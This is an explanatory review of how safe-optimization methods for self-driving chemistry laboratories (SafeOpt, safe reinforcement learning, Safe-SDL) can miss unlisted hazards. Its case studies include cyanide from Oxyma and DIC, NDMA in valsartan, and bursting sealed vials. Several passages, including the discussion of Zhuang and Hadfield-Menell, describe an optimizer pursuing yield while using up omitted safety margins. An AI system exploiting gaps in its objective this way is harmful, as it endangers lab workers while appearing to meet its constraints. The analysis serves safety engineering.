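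Measurements made beforehand can supply the same kind of knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained another version of their wax system to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it had no infrared camera during them. It lifted at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary, because the ordinary images contained little information about heat. A laboratory could similarly put pressure gauges on a few vials in preliminary runs and use the readings to set a temperature limit for the rest.

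Software that reads technical documents might also supply some of this knowledge, since it would not depend only on the campaign's data. Stenger and colleagues discuss combining Bayesian optimization with language models that draw on documentation and expert guidance. They consider the safety and reliability of such systems an open question that needs thorough testing on real hardware.

Finally, the robot cannot enter *D* if it never leaves conditions known to be safe for *h*. The initial safe set does not guarantee such conditions, because the theorem requires its members to satisfy only the listed constraints. Newer algorithms keep this definition. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), a starting condition qualifies if each listed constraint function is above its threshold there, and the software later checks new conditions using the same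 functions.

In practice, the initial safe set may be safer than its definition requires. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning telecommunications antennas, describes experts choosing safe starting settings from current practice. If chemists have run a recipe 50 times at 60 °C without a burst vial, they have also informally tested the pressure, even if nobody recorded it. Those runs are decent evidence about sudden failures, but much weaker evidence about a valve that corrodes over months or a vapour that nobody can smell.

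That experience also covers only the initial safe set. Beyond it, the software extends the certified region using the listed margins alone, and the 50 uneventful runs do not count as evidence about pressure.

### The vial at 76 °C

In the earlier example, the only listed constraint was the 15 K limit on the liquid's temperature rise, and the software certified every temperature up to 76 °C after a run at 60 °C. Suppose the pressure exceeds the vial's rating at 70 °C and, for simplicity, that the vial fails immediately.

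The chemist's recipe at 60 °C is harmless. In the next trial, at 76 °C, the vial bursts even though the liquid stays within 15 K of the block. The theorem remains true because its safety clause covers only the temperature rise, which was acceptable.

The software allowed a step of 16 degrees based only on the temperature margin. A person raising the temperature by 3 or 4 degrees at a time might have noticed a bulging cap at 68 °C. If the reaction had given off less heat, leaving a guaranteed margin of 12 K instead of 8 K, the software would have certified temperatures up to 84 °C. Good results on a listed constraint can therefore expose the vial to greater danger from an unlisted hazard.

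### When the search for yield increases the danger

The two-laboratory argument doesn't determine *p*, so it doesn't show that optimization is worse than picking conditions at random. Whether it is worse depends on how the objective relates to the hazard.

In the example, the certified region runs from 44 °C to 76 °C, but the vial fails in the top 6 of those 32 degrees. A robot choosing temperatures at random from that region has about a 19% chance of entering the dangerous part in each trial, and about a 98% chance of entering it at least once in 20 trials.

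An optimizer differs from random trials partly in how soon the robot reaches dangerous temperatures and partly in how often it returns to them. Suppose a vial above 70 °C fails one time in ten. Twenty random trials would include about four in that range and cause about 0.4 failures on average. If the yield rises with temperature, an optimizer might run 15 of its 20 trials there and cause 1.5 failures on average.

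This pattern is likely in chemistry because raising the temperature or concentration often increases both the yield and the hazard. A warmer mixture reacts faster but also gives off more vapour. A more concentrated one makes more product in each vial but also releases more heat. Yield and hazard are especially closely linked when a reaction releases one molecule of gas for each molecule of product, because the vial with the highest yield also makes the most gas.

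Searching for a higher yield can also reduce an unlisted hazard. If a toxic by-product forms from the same starting material as the desired product, a higher yield leaves less material for the by-product. If the product decomposes when it gets hot, the search will end at a moderate temperature. The software's choices may hardly affect some other hazards, such as a cracked vial.

SafeOpt usually starts by exploring the edge of the certified region, so it may try 76 °C early on even if the best yield is at 50 °C. An ordinary optimizer would be less likely to try that temperature once its model predicted poor yields at high temperatures. Exploring the edge helps SafeOpt learn about its listed constraints, but it can also lead the software towards an unlisted hazard that has no connection with yield.

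Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about things that an objective omits. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, and a machine maximizes an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so once the machine reaches that limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

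The first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase something in its objective, so the state would not have been the best one for that objective.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may do no harm if that minimum is tolerable. The main theorem also assumes that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, complete optimization takes the person's overall welfare below any chosen level, however good the starting state was.

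In the vial example, the objective would be yield and the omitted attribute would be the pressure margin. The theorem explains why a search might use up that margin, but it does not imply that a vial will burst. A better catalyst might raise the yield at a lower temperature, so a higher yield need not reduce the margin. The listed constraints may also stop the search long before the margin is gone.

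Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for an objective that omits some attributes. The machine can hold the omitted attributes at their original values, or a person can regularly inspect the state and revise the objective. Both work in the model, but neither is easy to apply to a pressure that nobody measures, because the first requires the machine to control that pressure and the second requires the person to see how it has changed.

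### Other formal methods share the limit

The same limit applies to other methods that choose actions based on a fixed set of measurements and judge safety by a fixed list. In safe reinforcement learning, for example, a machine learns by trial and error while keeping the expected total of a given cost below a budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes software that simulates each plan in many plausible models of the machine's behavior and requires the plan to stay within the budget in all of them.

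This method accounts only for uncertainty about how the machine moves. All the models use the same cost function, so if a car's cost function counts only collisions, even the most pessimistic model assigns no cost to anything else. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that they need to assume some prior knowledge, because without it safety is "generally ill-posed".

Another approach computes the states from which failure has become unavoidable, so that a controller can avoid them. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), engineers had in practice used it only for hand-written collision constraints. The paper extends the method to failures that a camera can see, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. This could help with a dropped vial, but the pressure in an intact vial is still invisible to a camera.

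*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a full safety system for self-driving laboratories. It describes the laboratory with a list of numbers, the state vector *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of materials and progress through the procedure. The operating domain is the set of states in which every constraint *cᵢ*(*x*) is at most zero. These constraints can cover equipment limits, incompatible chemicals, places a robot arm must not enter and the required order of steps.

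Control barrier functions keep the laboratory inside its limits while equipment is running. Each function measures the margin to a limit, and the controller restricts how fast that margin may shrink. For a reactor that must not exceed 100 °C, the margin *m* is 100 °C minus the reactor's temperature. A common rule allows *m* to fall by at most 10% of its current value per minute. At 80 °C the reactor may warm by up to 2 °C per minute, at 95 °C by up to 0.5 °C per minute, and at 100 °C not at all. If the AI requests faster heating, the controller substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule. If the model of the reactor is right and such a command always exists, a reactor that starts within the limit stays within it.

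Laboratory software also sends discrete commands, such as adding a reagent, and *Safe-SDL* handles these with a transaction protocol. The software records the request, locks the equipment and saves a snapshot of its state. It then simulates the operation and checks the result against the constraints. The robot acts only if the check succeeds, and the software then confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state. In one example, an AI planner sends a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will rise to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

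The example shows an advantage over SafeOpt, since a simulation with good physics can predict a hazard before any sensor detects it. With a reliable model of headspace pressure, the system could have refused to heat the vial to 76 °C. But somebody has to include pressure in the model. The mathematics assumes that the state vector "encompasses all relevant system variables", and the two-laboratory argument applies to any variable the vector omits. If the caps are not part of *x*, laboratories A and B have the same state, and the controller permits the same commands in both.

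*Safe-SDL* relies on several layers of protection, so that lower checks can stop an error in planning. This is sensible for a bad command or a software bug, but it does not help with a missing variable. The simulation, the constraint check and the barrier function all work from the same description of the laboratory, so one omission from that description can make all three miss the hazard.

The paper acknowledges the problem, reporting that analyses of incidents typically find gaps in the operating domain, "inadequate sensing for relevant state variables" or too little checking of AI-generated procedures. In one incident, mass spectrometry could not distinguish an unexpected by-product from the intended compound because the two had the same mass. The system continued as if the synthesis had worked and ended up with a complex mixture. This was mainly a scientific failure, but it shows how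 a state vector can be wrong even when no instrument malfunctions.

One performance measure the paper proposes is the share of the intended operating space in which the laboratory can work safely. It has a similar weakness, because it counts conditions rather than hazards. A laboratory could score 100% even if its hazard list omitted headspace pressure.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that the theorems' assumptions are stated openly, and that a proof about the temperature rise was never meant to cover pressure. A calculation of the load a beam can carry is still useful even though it does not cover rust. Fiedler and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of SafeOpt's assumptions, say that the user has to decide which assumptions are reliable. Choosing which hazards to list is part of the same responsibility.

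The two-laboratory argument also applies to people. A chemist who saw only the yields and the listed measurements could not tell A from B. Chemists do better when they know about solvents, glassware and earlier accidents, and they can put that knowledge into the constraints. If they do, the software will apply it as consistently at night as during the day, which few people would.

A conditional proof can help after an accident. If a vial bursts while the temperature rise is within its limit, investigators know that the optimizer worked as specified, so they can look for a missing constraint instead of a bug in the code.

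A laboratory can add constraints to the list. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that constraints "can represent any quantity", including ones that depend on the environment. To include pressure, the laboratory would define a second constraint function as the vial's pressure rating minus the measured pressure. The same theorem would then cover both constraints with no change to the mathematics, and if its assumptions held for the new function, the software would be very unlikely to send a vial to 76 °C. Adding the constraint would require more equipment and experiments.

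This seems right as a defence of the theorems, but the claim that nobody promised more is less convincing when applied to the prose around them. Berkenkamp and colleagues promise in their introduction to optimize on a real robot "without failures", on the grounds that the algorithm tries no unsafe settings. *Safe-SDL* describes its operating domain as the boundaries within which the AI's actions are "guaranteed to be safe". A specialist will read "safe" as "within the listed constraints", but a laboratory manager deciding whether the robot can run overnight may well not.

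Researchers can add a constraint for any measurable hazard, but someone must first think of the hazard and find a way to measure it in every trial. If a reaction forms a toxic compound that nobody expects, the laboratory staff do not know which instrument to buy or what to look for.

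## By-products the analysis does not look for

A laboratory can miss an unexpected by-product even when it has a suitable instrument for detecting it. The chromatograph in the laboratory with the capped vials separates most of what dissolves in a sample, but the software keeps only the size of the product's peak relative to the standard's. Some by-products never produce a peak, and nobody identifies the peaks that others produce.

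### How a dangerous product escapes a yield measurement

Some by-products leave the liquid before the robot takes a sample. Hydrogen cyanide is a gas above 25.6 °C, according to *Hydrogen Cyanide (AC)*, a data sheet from NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute. In a heated vial, much of it can collect in the headspace while the sampling needle draws only liquid.

The detector can also miss a compound that stays dissolved. Most liquid chromatographs shine ultraviolet light through the stream leaving the column and record how much of it the stream absorbs. A compound that does not absorb at the chosen wavelength gives no peak, and one that absorbs weakly gives a peak too small for its amount. If a by-product is 1% as abundant as the product and absorbs one-fiftieth as strongly, its peak is 0.02% the size of the product's, which is easy to lose in the noise.

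Two compounds can leave the column together, so their peaks merge. If the true yield is 90% and a by-product adds the equivalent of 4 points to the same peak, the software records 94%. An optimizer treats those 4 points as an improvement and runs more trials under similar conditions, which makes it more likely to select recipes that make the by-product.

A very toxic by-product can also be dangerous in amounts too small to detect from the yield. Repeat measurements of a yield often differ by one or two percentage points, which is enough to hide a side reaction that consumes 0.5% of a reagent. Even a yield of 99% leaves room for such a reaction.

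Analyzing a sample shows what the mixture contains at one moment. The rest of the liquid stays in the vial and may keep reacting for hours after the software records the result.

Other methods can detect some of these by-products. Gas chromatography suits volatile compounds, and mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by mass, can detect many compounds that absorb no ultraviolet light. But a laboratory has to decide to use these methods and set them up for the right kind of substance.

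### Hydrogen cyanide from a safer reagent

Peptides are chains of amino acids. To extend the chain, chemists first activate the acid group of one amino acid with a coupling reagent, often diisopropylcarbodiimide (DIC). They usually include an additive that improves the coupling and helps stop the amino acid from turning into its mirror image. HOBt and HOAt were the standard additives until researchers reported that they could explode.

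Subirós-Funosas, Prohens and colleagues (2009, *Oxyma*) tested Oxyma as a replacement for HOBt. Calorimetry, which measures the heat a substance gives off as it decomposes, suggested a lower risk of explosion, the hazard that had made a replacement necessary. Oxyma also gave better couplings than HOBt in both automated and manual synthesis, and at least matched HOAt. But calorimetry could not show whether Oxyma would form a toxic gas with the reagent chemists would mix it with.

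*Fast Solution-Phase and Liquid-Phase Peptide Syntheses (SolPSS and LPPS)* (2023) describes Oxyma as still the first choice for manual, automated and microwave-assisted synthesis on a solid support. It calls the combination of Oxyma and DIC the benchmark, partly because of its "excellent safety profile".

Four years earlier, McFarland, Buser and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly had found that the same pair of reagents produced hydrogen cyanide under ambient conditions while they were activating amino acids (*Generation of Hydrogen Cyanide from the Reaction of Oxyma*, 2019). The gas interferes with the use of oxygen in nearly every organ and can kill quickly.

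Gui, Adjiman and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Most Kinetically Influential Reaction Pathway Driving the Generation of HCN*, summarize how the reaction works and support the main steps with quantum-chemical calculations. Oxyma and DIC first join into a linear compound, which then closes into a ring, an oxadiazole, and releases one molecule of hydrogen cyanide. The linear compound is so unstable at room temperature that McFarland's team had to cool the mixture to −30 °C to detect it. They used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. They also used NMR, along with high-resolution mass spectrometry, to work out the ring's structure.

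The reaction should produce one molecule of hydrogen cyanide for each molecule of oxadiazole, but McFarland's team found appreciably less cyanide than oxadiazole in the liquid. The missing cyanide had probably escaped into the gas above the liquid. Even a laboratory that tested its liquid samples for cyanide could therefore have underestimated how much the reaction had made.

It was reasonable to doubt that this mattered in practice, because the first experiments contained no amine, which the activated amino acid normally attaches to. Albericio, who had helped introduce Oxyma, and his coworkers suggested that the problem might be less pronounced in a real coupling. Erny, Lundqvist and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Minimizing HCN in DIC/Oxyma mediated amide bond forming reactions* by running complete couplings on resin beads, the usual solid support.

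They tracked the oxadiazole instead of the gas because the oxadiazole is easy to detect with ultraviolet light. They combined equal amounts of amino acid, Oxyma and DIC at room temperature in dimethylformamide (DMF), the standard solvent. After an hour of activation, they added the mixture to the resin and used a colour test to see when the coupling was complete.

| Stage | Oxyma converted, with an equal amount of hydrogen cyanide | Coupling |
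|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes into activation | 0.21% | Not started |
| 1 hour into activation | 0.28% | Not started |
| 30 minutes after adding to the resin | 0.32% | Incomplete |
| 2.5 hours after adding to the resin | 0.48% | Complete |
| 20 hours after adding to the resin | 0.94% | Complete |

The amine did not prevent the side reaction. About half of the hydrogen cyanide formed after the colour test had shown that the coupling was complete. If a robot recorded the result at 2.5 hours and left the rack until morning, the vials would then contain nearly twice as much of the gas, but a second measurement of the coupling would show no change.

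By the time the coupling was complete, the reaction had made only 166 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide per mole of amino acid coupled. At that rate, a vial coupling a tenth of a millimole makes about 17 micrograms, far too little to affect the pressure. Spread through one cubic metre of air, that is about one three-thousandth of 50 parts per million (ppm), which NIOSH defines as immediately dangerous to life or health. A single small vial is therefore unlikely to harm anyone in a ventilated room. Erny and colleagues consider the conversion chemically insignificant, but note that the amount of gas would be appreciable at factory scale. The risk in a robotic laboratory falls somewhere in between, depending on how many vials it runs and whether they share a closed enclosure.

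### Reducing the cyanide

The amount of cyanide formed depended strongly on the solvent. In a second set of couplings, Erny and colleagues mixed all the ingredients at once, again with equal amounts of the three reagents. After 20 hours in DMF, 0.74% of the Oxyma had reacted to give cyanide, compared with 0.45% in N-butylpyrrolidinone (NBP), a greener solvent. An equal mixture of NBP and ethyl acetate gave 0.20%, and one part NBP to four parts ethyl acetate gave 0.09%. That last mixture also gave the fastest coupling, so choosing among the four solvents for speed alone would also have produced the least cyanide.

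This result held only for equal amounts of the reagents. When the team changed the proportions, the ranking of the solvents also changed, for reasons they could not explain. A solvent that suppresses the gas at one reagent ratio therefore needs retesting if the ratio changes.

They also tried adding dimethyl trisulfide, a scavenger that turns the hydrogen cyanide into less hazardous methyl thiocyanate as it forms. NMR measurements showed less cyanide in the solution as they added more scavenger, while the coupling went just as fast.

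That experiment closely resembles the two-laboratory case in the argument about unlisted hazards. The mixtures with and without scavenger contained different amounts of cyanide but gave nearly the same coupling results. Software that received only those results could not have identified the more dangerous mixture. The oxadiazole peak would not have identified it either, because the scavenger acts on cyanide that has already formed.

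Gui and colleagues stress that neither remedy eliminates the gas. A laboratory can also stop the reaction as soon as the coupling is complete, which would avoid about half of the cyanide in the table. In *Minimizing side reactions during amide formation using DIC and oxymapure*, Manne, El-Faham and Albericio found that about 1% of the Oxyma formed the linear compound in a practical synthesis, and that they could reduce or even suppress the linear compound's conversion to oxadiazole and cyanide. Manne's group has a protocol that adds the Oxyma last, but Gui and colleagues warn that this probably makes the amino acid more likely to turn into its mirror image, one of the problems Oxyma is used to prevent.

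Replacing DIC looks more promising. A related reagent, tert-butylethylcarbodiimide (TBEC), forms no hydrogen cyanide with Oxyma and can couple as well as DIC or better. When Gui and colleagues wrote, TBEC was more expensive than DIC, and they wanted more study before manufacturers adopted it. Fantoni, Orlandin and colleagues have since used it with Oxyma in greener solvents (*Solid phase peptide synthesis using side-chain unprotected arginine and histidine*, 2024).

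The hazard is now easy to look up. The supplier Merck Millipore warns about it on its product page for Oxyma and suggests TBEC instead. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Peptide Synthesis*, a guide from an industry group at the American Chemical Society, lists it alongside the explosive hazard of HOBt. But Oxyma had been in use for ten years before the 2019 report. Someone compiling a table of incompatible chemicals from the literature in 2018 would have had no reason to list Oxyma with DIC, and software that checked plans against that table would have approved the pair every time.

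### A carcinogen in a drug that passed its tests

Valsartan is a common drug for high blood pressure. In November 2011 one of its manufacturers, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical in China, approved a process change that included using a particular solvent. *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, records that the company wanted to improve the process, raise the yield and lower costs. An optimizer in a self-driving laboratory might well be given the same goals.

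The company's valsartan turned out to contain N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) cites the company's finding that NDMA formed in the step that builds one of the rings in the drug molecule. A treatment that destroyed a leftover reagent could also react with traces of an amine to form NDMA. The amine might have come from the breakdown of the solvent, DMF, or from impurities already in it. A chemist who assumed the solvent was inert would have had little reason to suspect it.

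NDMA was "not detected by routine tests", according to EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines following detection of impurity* (2018). An ordinary impurity limit can be far too high for a compound like NDMA. One manufacturer reported that its process could form a different nitroso compound, which did not cause mutations in a standard test. It controlled that compound only as an "unspecified" impurity, below 0.10%, or 1,000 ppm. EMA's *Sartan medicines* gives a limit of 0.3 ppm for NDMA in valsartan, which is more than 3,000 times lower. Three of Zhejiang Huahai's batches contained between 4.4 and 10 ppm of NDMA. The highest level was 33 times the permitted amount but only 0.001% of the material, so that batch could easily have met a 0.10% limit on unspecified impurities.

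Manufacturers do use more sensitive tests, but they choose them based on the impurities they expect. *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., and Janet Woodcock, M.D* (2018) explains that someone has to recognize that an impurity could form before anyone knows to test for it. Nobody had expected NDMA at these levels. After learning of the problem, FDA scientists developed a method that analyses the vapour above a sample by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry.

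On 6 June 2018, some six and a half years after approving the change, the company received a customer's complaint about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* (2018) counts patients' exposure from July 2012 and puts the lifetime risk of cancer at about 1 in 5,000 for someone who took the highest dose every day. The FDA estimated one extra case among 8,000 such patients over four years. It later added in its *Statement on the agency’s ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* that the true risk was probably much lower, since most patients had received far less NDMA than the calculation assumed.

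The company and the FDA disagreed about whether the company should have found the problem sooner. The company argued that NDMA was hard to detect and that predicting its formation went beyond normal industry practice. Gottlieb and Woodcock's August 2018 statement gives this argument some support. They wrote that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in the process, and that an inspection would not have identified the risk.

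The FDA's warning letter three months later was more critical of the company. Chromatograms from validation batches made in 2012 showed at least one unidentified peak in the region where NDMA was likely to appear. The company had known of a peak there in its solvent tests but took it for noise and did not investigate further. The two FDA documents are consistent, because the company could have tried to identify the peak even though inspectors could hardly search the records for NDMA before they suspected it.

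The process change does not explain all of the contamination. The FDA also found NDMA in batches from a process that did not use the solvent in question. EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines* reports a related probable carcinogen, NDEA, in valsartan that the company had made by its older process. The older process was therefore not clean even before the company changed it to improve the yield.

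Contamination can also come from the ingredients. FDA inspectors found NDEA in solvent from a company that recovered used solvent for valsartan production. The same recipe can give a clean or a contaminated product depending on the batch of solvent. This variation would break the safety theorem's assumption that a constraint is a fixed function of the conditions, even if a laboratory had listed the impurity and measured it in every trial.

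### An explosion before the analysis

A reaction product can explode before anyone can analyse it. On 10 March 2016 an undergraduate at Texas Tech University was collecting a dry powder from a glass vial for further analysis when the vial exploded. The university's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* attributes the accident to a step that somebody left out when copying a published procedure. Without that step, the reaction left an explosive diazonium salt, which the student's metal spatula set off. The injuries were superficial, and the student was back in class the next day.

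The powder exploded on the way to an instrument, so a better instrument would not have helped. The university recommends checking every synthesis beforehand for explosive by-products and intermediates, treating unintended products as explosive until shown otherwise, and using antistatic plastic tools. A robot would have kept the student's hands away from the vial, but it would have followed the same incomplete procedure.

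### What an optimizer could do to a side reaction

No self-driving laboratory seems to have reported a search that increased a toxic by-product in this way. The following is an inference from these cases and from how the software chooses trials.

Suppose an optimizer can vary the solvent, the reagent ratio and the temperature. One recipe gives a 95% yield and turns 0.1% of a reagent into something toxic. Another gives a 96% yield and turns 1% of the reagent into the same substance. The software ranks the second recipe higher, although it makes ten times as much of the toxic product. The temperature probe would probably not trigger a response, because such a small side reaction usually gives off too little heat to use up the 15 K margin.

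Each of the three variables can shift the balance between the main reaction and a side reaction. Heating speeds up most reactions, but by different factors. Changing the reagent ratio can leave more of one reagent unused and free to react with something else. A new solvent can alter several reaction rates at once, or itself react, as DMF may have done in the valsartan process. The variables can also interact, as the solvent and the reagent ratio did in Erny and colleagues' work, so a safety test that changes one at a time may miss the worst combination.

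The search could just as well reduce the by-product. With equal amounts of the three reagents, an optimizer rewarded for fast coupling would have found the solvent mixture that made the least cyanide, but only by luck, because nothing in its data distinguished a fast recipe that made little cyanide from one that made a lot.

Once a coupling is complete, the yield stops rising, so an optimizer that scores only yield will rate 3 hours and 20 hours about the same. Small random measurement errors may determine which it recommends. If the laboratory also rewards short runs, perhaps just to get through more vials, the optimizer will tend to choose shorter reactions, which produce less of any by-product that keeps forming after the coupling is complete.

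A chemist who knows about the cyanide can add a constraint function for the oxadiazole, equal to the largest acceptable amount minus the measured amount. The laboratory's existing chromatograph might be able to measure the compound, since it absorbs ultraviolet light. Before 2019, however, its peak in the chromatogram would have been unidentified.

A laboratory could also set a limit on the combined size of all unidentified peaks. A low enough limit might have drawn attention to the oxadiazole, and perhaps to the peak that Zhejiang Huahai took for noise. It would still miss any by-product that evaporates, absorbs no light or sits underneath the product's peak. A low limit would also interrupt the search often, and each time a chemist would have to identify a compound that is usually harmless.

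## Pressure in sealed vials

A peptide coupling can release a worrying amount of hydrogen cyanide without noticeably raising the pressure in its vial. Otherwise harmless gases, such as steam, nitrogen or carbon dioxide, will burst a vial if there is enough of them, and pressure builds quickly in a small headspace.

### Four sources of pressure

The air trapped under the cap expands as it warms. The solvent gives off vapour. The intended reaction may make a gas along with the product. The solvent, a reagent or the product may also decompose into gas.

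For a fixed amount of gas, the pressure is

*P* = *nRT*/*V*,

where *n* is the amount of gas in moles, *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *V* is the volume of the headspace. Gases in the same headspace each push on the walls as if the others were absent, so their partial pressures add up:

*P* = *P*(air) + *P*(vapour) + *P*(reaction gas) + *P*(decomposition gas).

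Vapour needs separate treatment because more liquid evaporates as the vial heats up. As long as some liquid remains, the vapour pressure of a pure solvent depends only on temperature and rises steeply with it. Heating a vial of water from 100 °C to 150 °C raises the pressure of the trapped air by 13%, but makes the steam pressure nearly five times as high.

*Lesson Learned from an Explosion during Chemical Synthesis* (Li and Wang, 2020) lists four factors behind explosions in closed systems: gas generation, rising temperature, a smaller volume and damage to the vessel. The first three correspond to *n*, *T* and *V* in the ideal gas law. Damage lowers the pressure that the vessel can withstand, so a scratched vial may fail in a run that a new vial of the same type would survive.

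### The vial at Oak Ridge

On 23 January 2014, a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory put 3 ml of a non-hazardous aqueous mixture into a 10 ml glass vial. The researcher sealed the vial with a rubber stopper and a crimped foil cap, placed it in a heating block set to 150 °C and left the room. Jefferson Lab's *Stopper Ejected during Heating of Non-Hazardous Sample* records that the stopper popped off and some of the contents sprayed out. Nobody was close enough to get hurt.

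The liquid left 7 ml of headspace. Air sealed in at 25 °C and normal pressure reaches about 1.4 bar at 150 °C, and steam adds about 4.8 bar. The total is roughly 6.2 bar absolute, or 5.2 bar above the pressure outside. If the mixture had also produced 1 millimole (mmol) of gas, that gas would have added about 5.0 bar (*nRT*/*V* = 0.001 × 8.314 × 423 ÷ 0.000007 ≈ 500,000 pascals).

The same calculation at other temperatures gives these pressures, in bar:

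| Temperature of the vial | Warmed air | Steam | Total without reaction gas | Added by 1 mmol of gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 °C | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 150 °C | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 170 °C | 1.5 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

A ceiling on the block temperature limits the pressure from air and, for a given solvent, from vapour, but it does much less to limit the pressure from gas that a reaction produces. At 60 °C, 1 mmol of gas raises the total pressure from 1.3 to 5.3 bar, nearly as high as water alone reaches at 150 °C. A reaction can easily produce that much, since 3 ml of a 0.33 molar solution contains 1 mmol of reagent, and each molecule may release one molecule of gas. Software that doubles the concentration doubles the amount of gas without changing the temperature. Filling the vial further also raises the pressure, because it leaves less headspace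 for the gas. With only 2 ml of headspace at 150 °C, the same 1 mmol adds 17.6 bar.

Jefferson Lab says the vial is unsuitable for heating liquids outside an autoclave, but gives no pressure rating. In an autoclave, steam surrounds the vial and presses on the stopper from outside. At the usual sterilizing temperature of 121 °C, the pressure inside the vial would exceed the pressure outside by about 1.3 bar, a quarter of the difference calculated for the open block.

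Makers of similar vials give a rough idea of how much pressure a cap can withstand. For a 10 ml crimp-top vial, Agilent strongly recommends a cap with a safety release above 45 pounds per square inch (psi), or 3.1 bar. MicroSolv warns that the cap and its rubber seal fail before the glass does, and that standard caps without pressure relief typically fail at or near 10 bar. The Oak Ridge estimate lies between these figures, so a failure there isn't surprising, though neither company was describing that vial.

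The researcher was repeating a published experiment, but the paper did not describe how the sample was contained. The first plan was to use an autoclave. A second plan, with a written hazard analysis, called for a pressure-rated vial in a fume hood. The researcher then moved the work to a bench in another laboratory without discussing the change with a supervisor, so the hazard analysis did not cover the experiment as it was performed.

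### How far to trust the calculation

The figure of 6.2 bar applies only if the whole vial reached 150 °C. If the liquid and the glass above it had reached only 90 °C, the total would have been about 1.9 bar. The calculation also leaves out that water expands as it heats, which shrinks the headspace by about 4% and raises the partial pressures of the air and gas by a similar amount. The pressure of a real gas differs slightly from *nRT*/*V*, and a vial sold as 10 ml may hold a little more.

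Solubility can matter much more than these corrections, since dissolved gas does not press on the cap. *Mechanochemical synthesis of hyper-crosslinked polymers* describes making a polymer by grinding the ingredients in a closed milling vessel with sensors for gas pressure and temperature. In that work, 3.2 mmol of the starting material released enough hydrogen chloride to raise the pressure above 12 bar. The researchers then added small amounts of liquid to dissolve the gas. Ethanol lowered the pressure, and with diethyl ether it never exceeded 0.42 bar.

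A search over solvents could therefore move between a harmless vial and a dangerous one while the yield changed very little.

Cooling condenses most of the vapour but leaves other gases in the vial. The 1 mmol of gas in the Oak Ridge example would still add 3.5 bar at room temperature. Waiting for the block to cool before opening the vials therefore protects a robot against steam, but not against the pressure from these other gases.

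### What the usual instruments read

The thermometer in a heating block measures the temperature of the block, not the sample. Eppendorf's *dipping your thermometer into your sample* explains that a probe inside each tube would be the simplest way to know the sample's temperature, but the tubes are small and a reused probe could contaminate them. The sensor therefore sits in the metal beside one of the wells.

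The sample can be much cooler than the heater. Union College's *Hot plate and sample temperature curves* shows sample blocks levelling off about 60 °C below a hot plate at 220 °C. A close-fitting heating block should narrow this gap, but its size depends on the equipment.

The liquid may also be hotter than the glass around it, because microwaves heat the liquid directly. *Efficient Solution-Phase Dipeptide Synthesis Using Titanium Tetrachloride and Microwave Heating* reports that, with a microwave reactor set to 40 °C, the external infrared sensor read up to 50 °C and a probe in the liquid read up to 60 °C. *My Twenty Years in Microwave Chemistry* reports differences of more than 100 °C between inside and outside in extreme cases. Even a 10-degree error matters for a sealed vial of water, because the steam pressure rises from 4.8 bar at 150 °C to 6.2 bar at 160 °C.

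A controller can make the problem worse by acting on the wrong temperature. *Autoclave reactor synthesis of upconversion nanoparticles, unreported variables, and safety considerations* (McGonigle, Glasgow and colleagues, 2025) describes a pressure vessel in which someone had accidentally left liquid between the metal body and its plastic liner. The reaction mixture heated poorly, so the controller kept the outside hotter until the liner softened and deformed.

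Pressure sensors elsewhere in the laboratory do not measure the pressure inside a sealed vial. A dosing pump may have one to detect a blocked needle, but once the needle withdraws and the robot caps the vial, that sensor measures only the pressure in the pump's own line.

The chromatograph measures the yield after the reaction. A vial that reached 9 bar without bursting can give the same yield as one that reached 2 bar. If chemists know that the reaction makes one molecule of gas per molecule of product, they can calculate from the yield how much gas must have formed, but too late to prevent the vial from bursting.

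### A probe at the wrong end

UCLA's *Blast of Pressurized Reaction Vessel Injures Researcher* describes an accident involving 320 ml of dicyclopentadiene, a flammable liquid, which a researcher had sealed in a 500 ml steel vessel with a Teflon liner. She had run the same experiment about 12 times before with the vessel between two heating coils in an oven. This time she placed it directly on top of one coil. Someone was watching the temperature, but the probe was on the lid.

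She planned to switch off the oven at 150 °C and let the vessel keep warming to 162 °C, but the reading climbed much faster than she expected. When it passed 160 °C, she opened the oven door to cool the vessel, and the blast knocked her down. She had cuts to her face and chest and temporarily lost her hearing in both ears.

Above 150 °C, dicyclopentadiene decomposes into flammable gases. UCLA concludes that the base of the vessel was probably much hotter than the probe on the lid indicated. If only 1% of the liquid had decomposed, with each molecule producing one molecule of gas, the pressure in the 180 ml headspace would have risen by nearly 5 bar.

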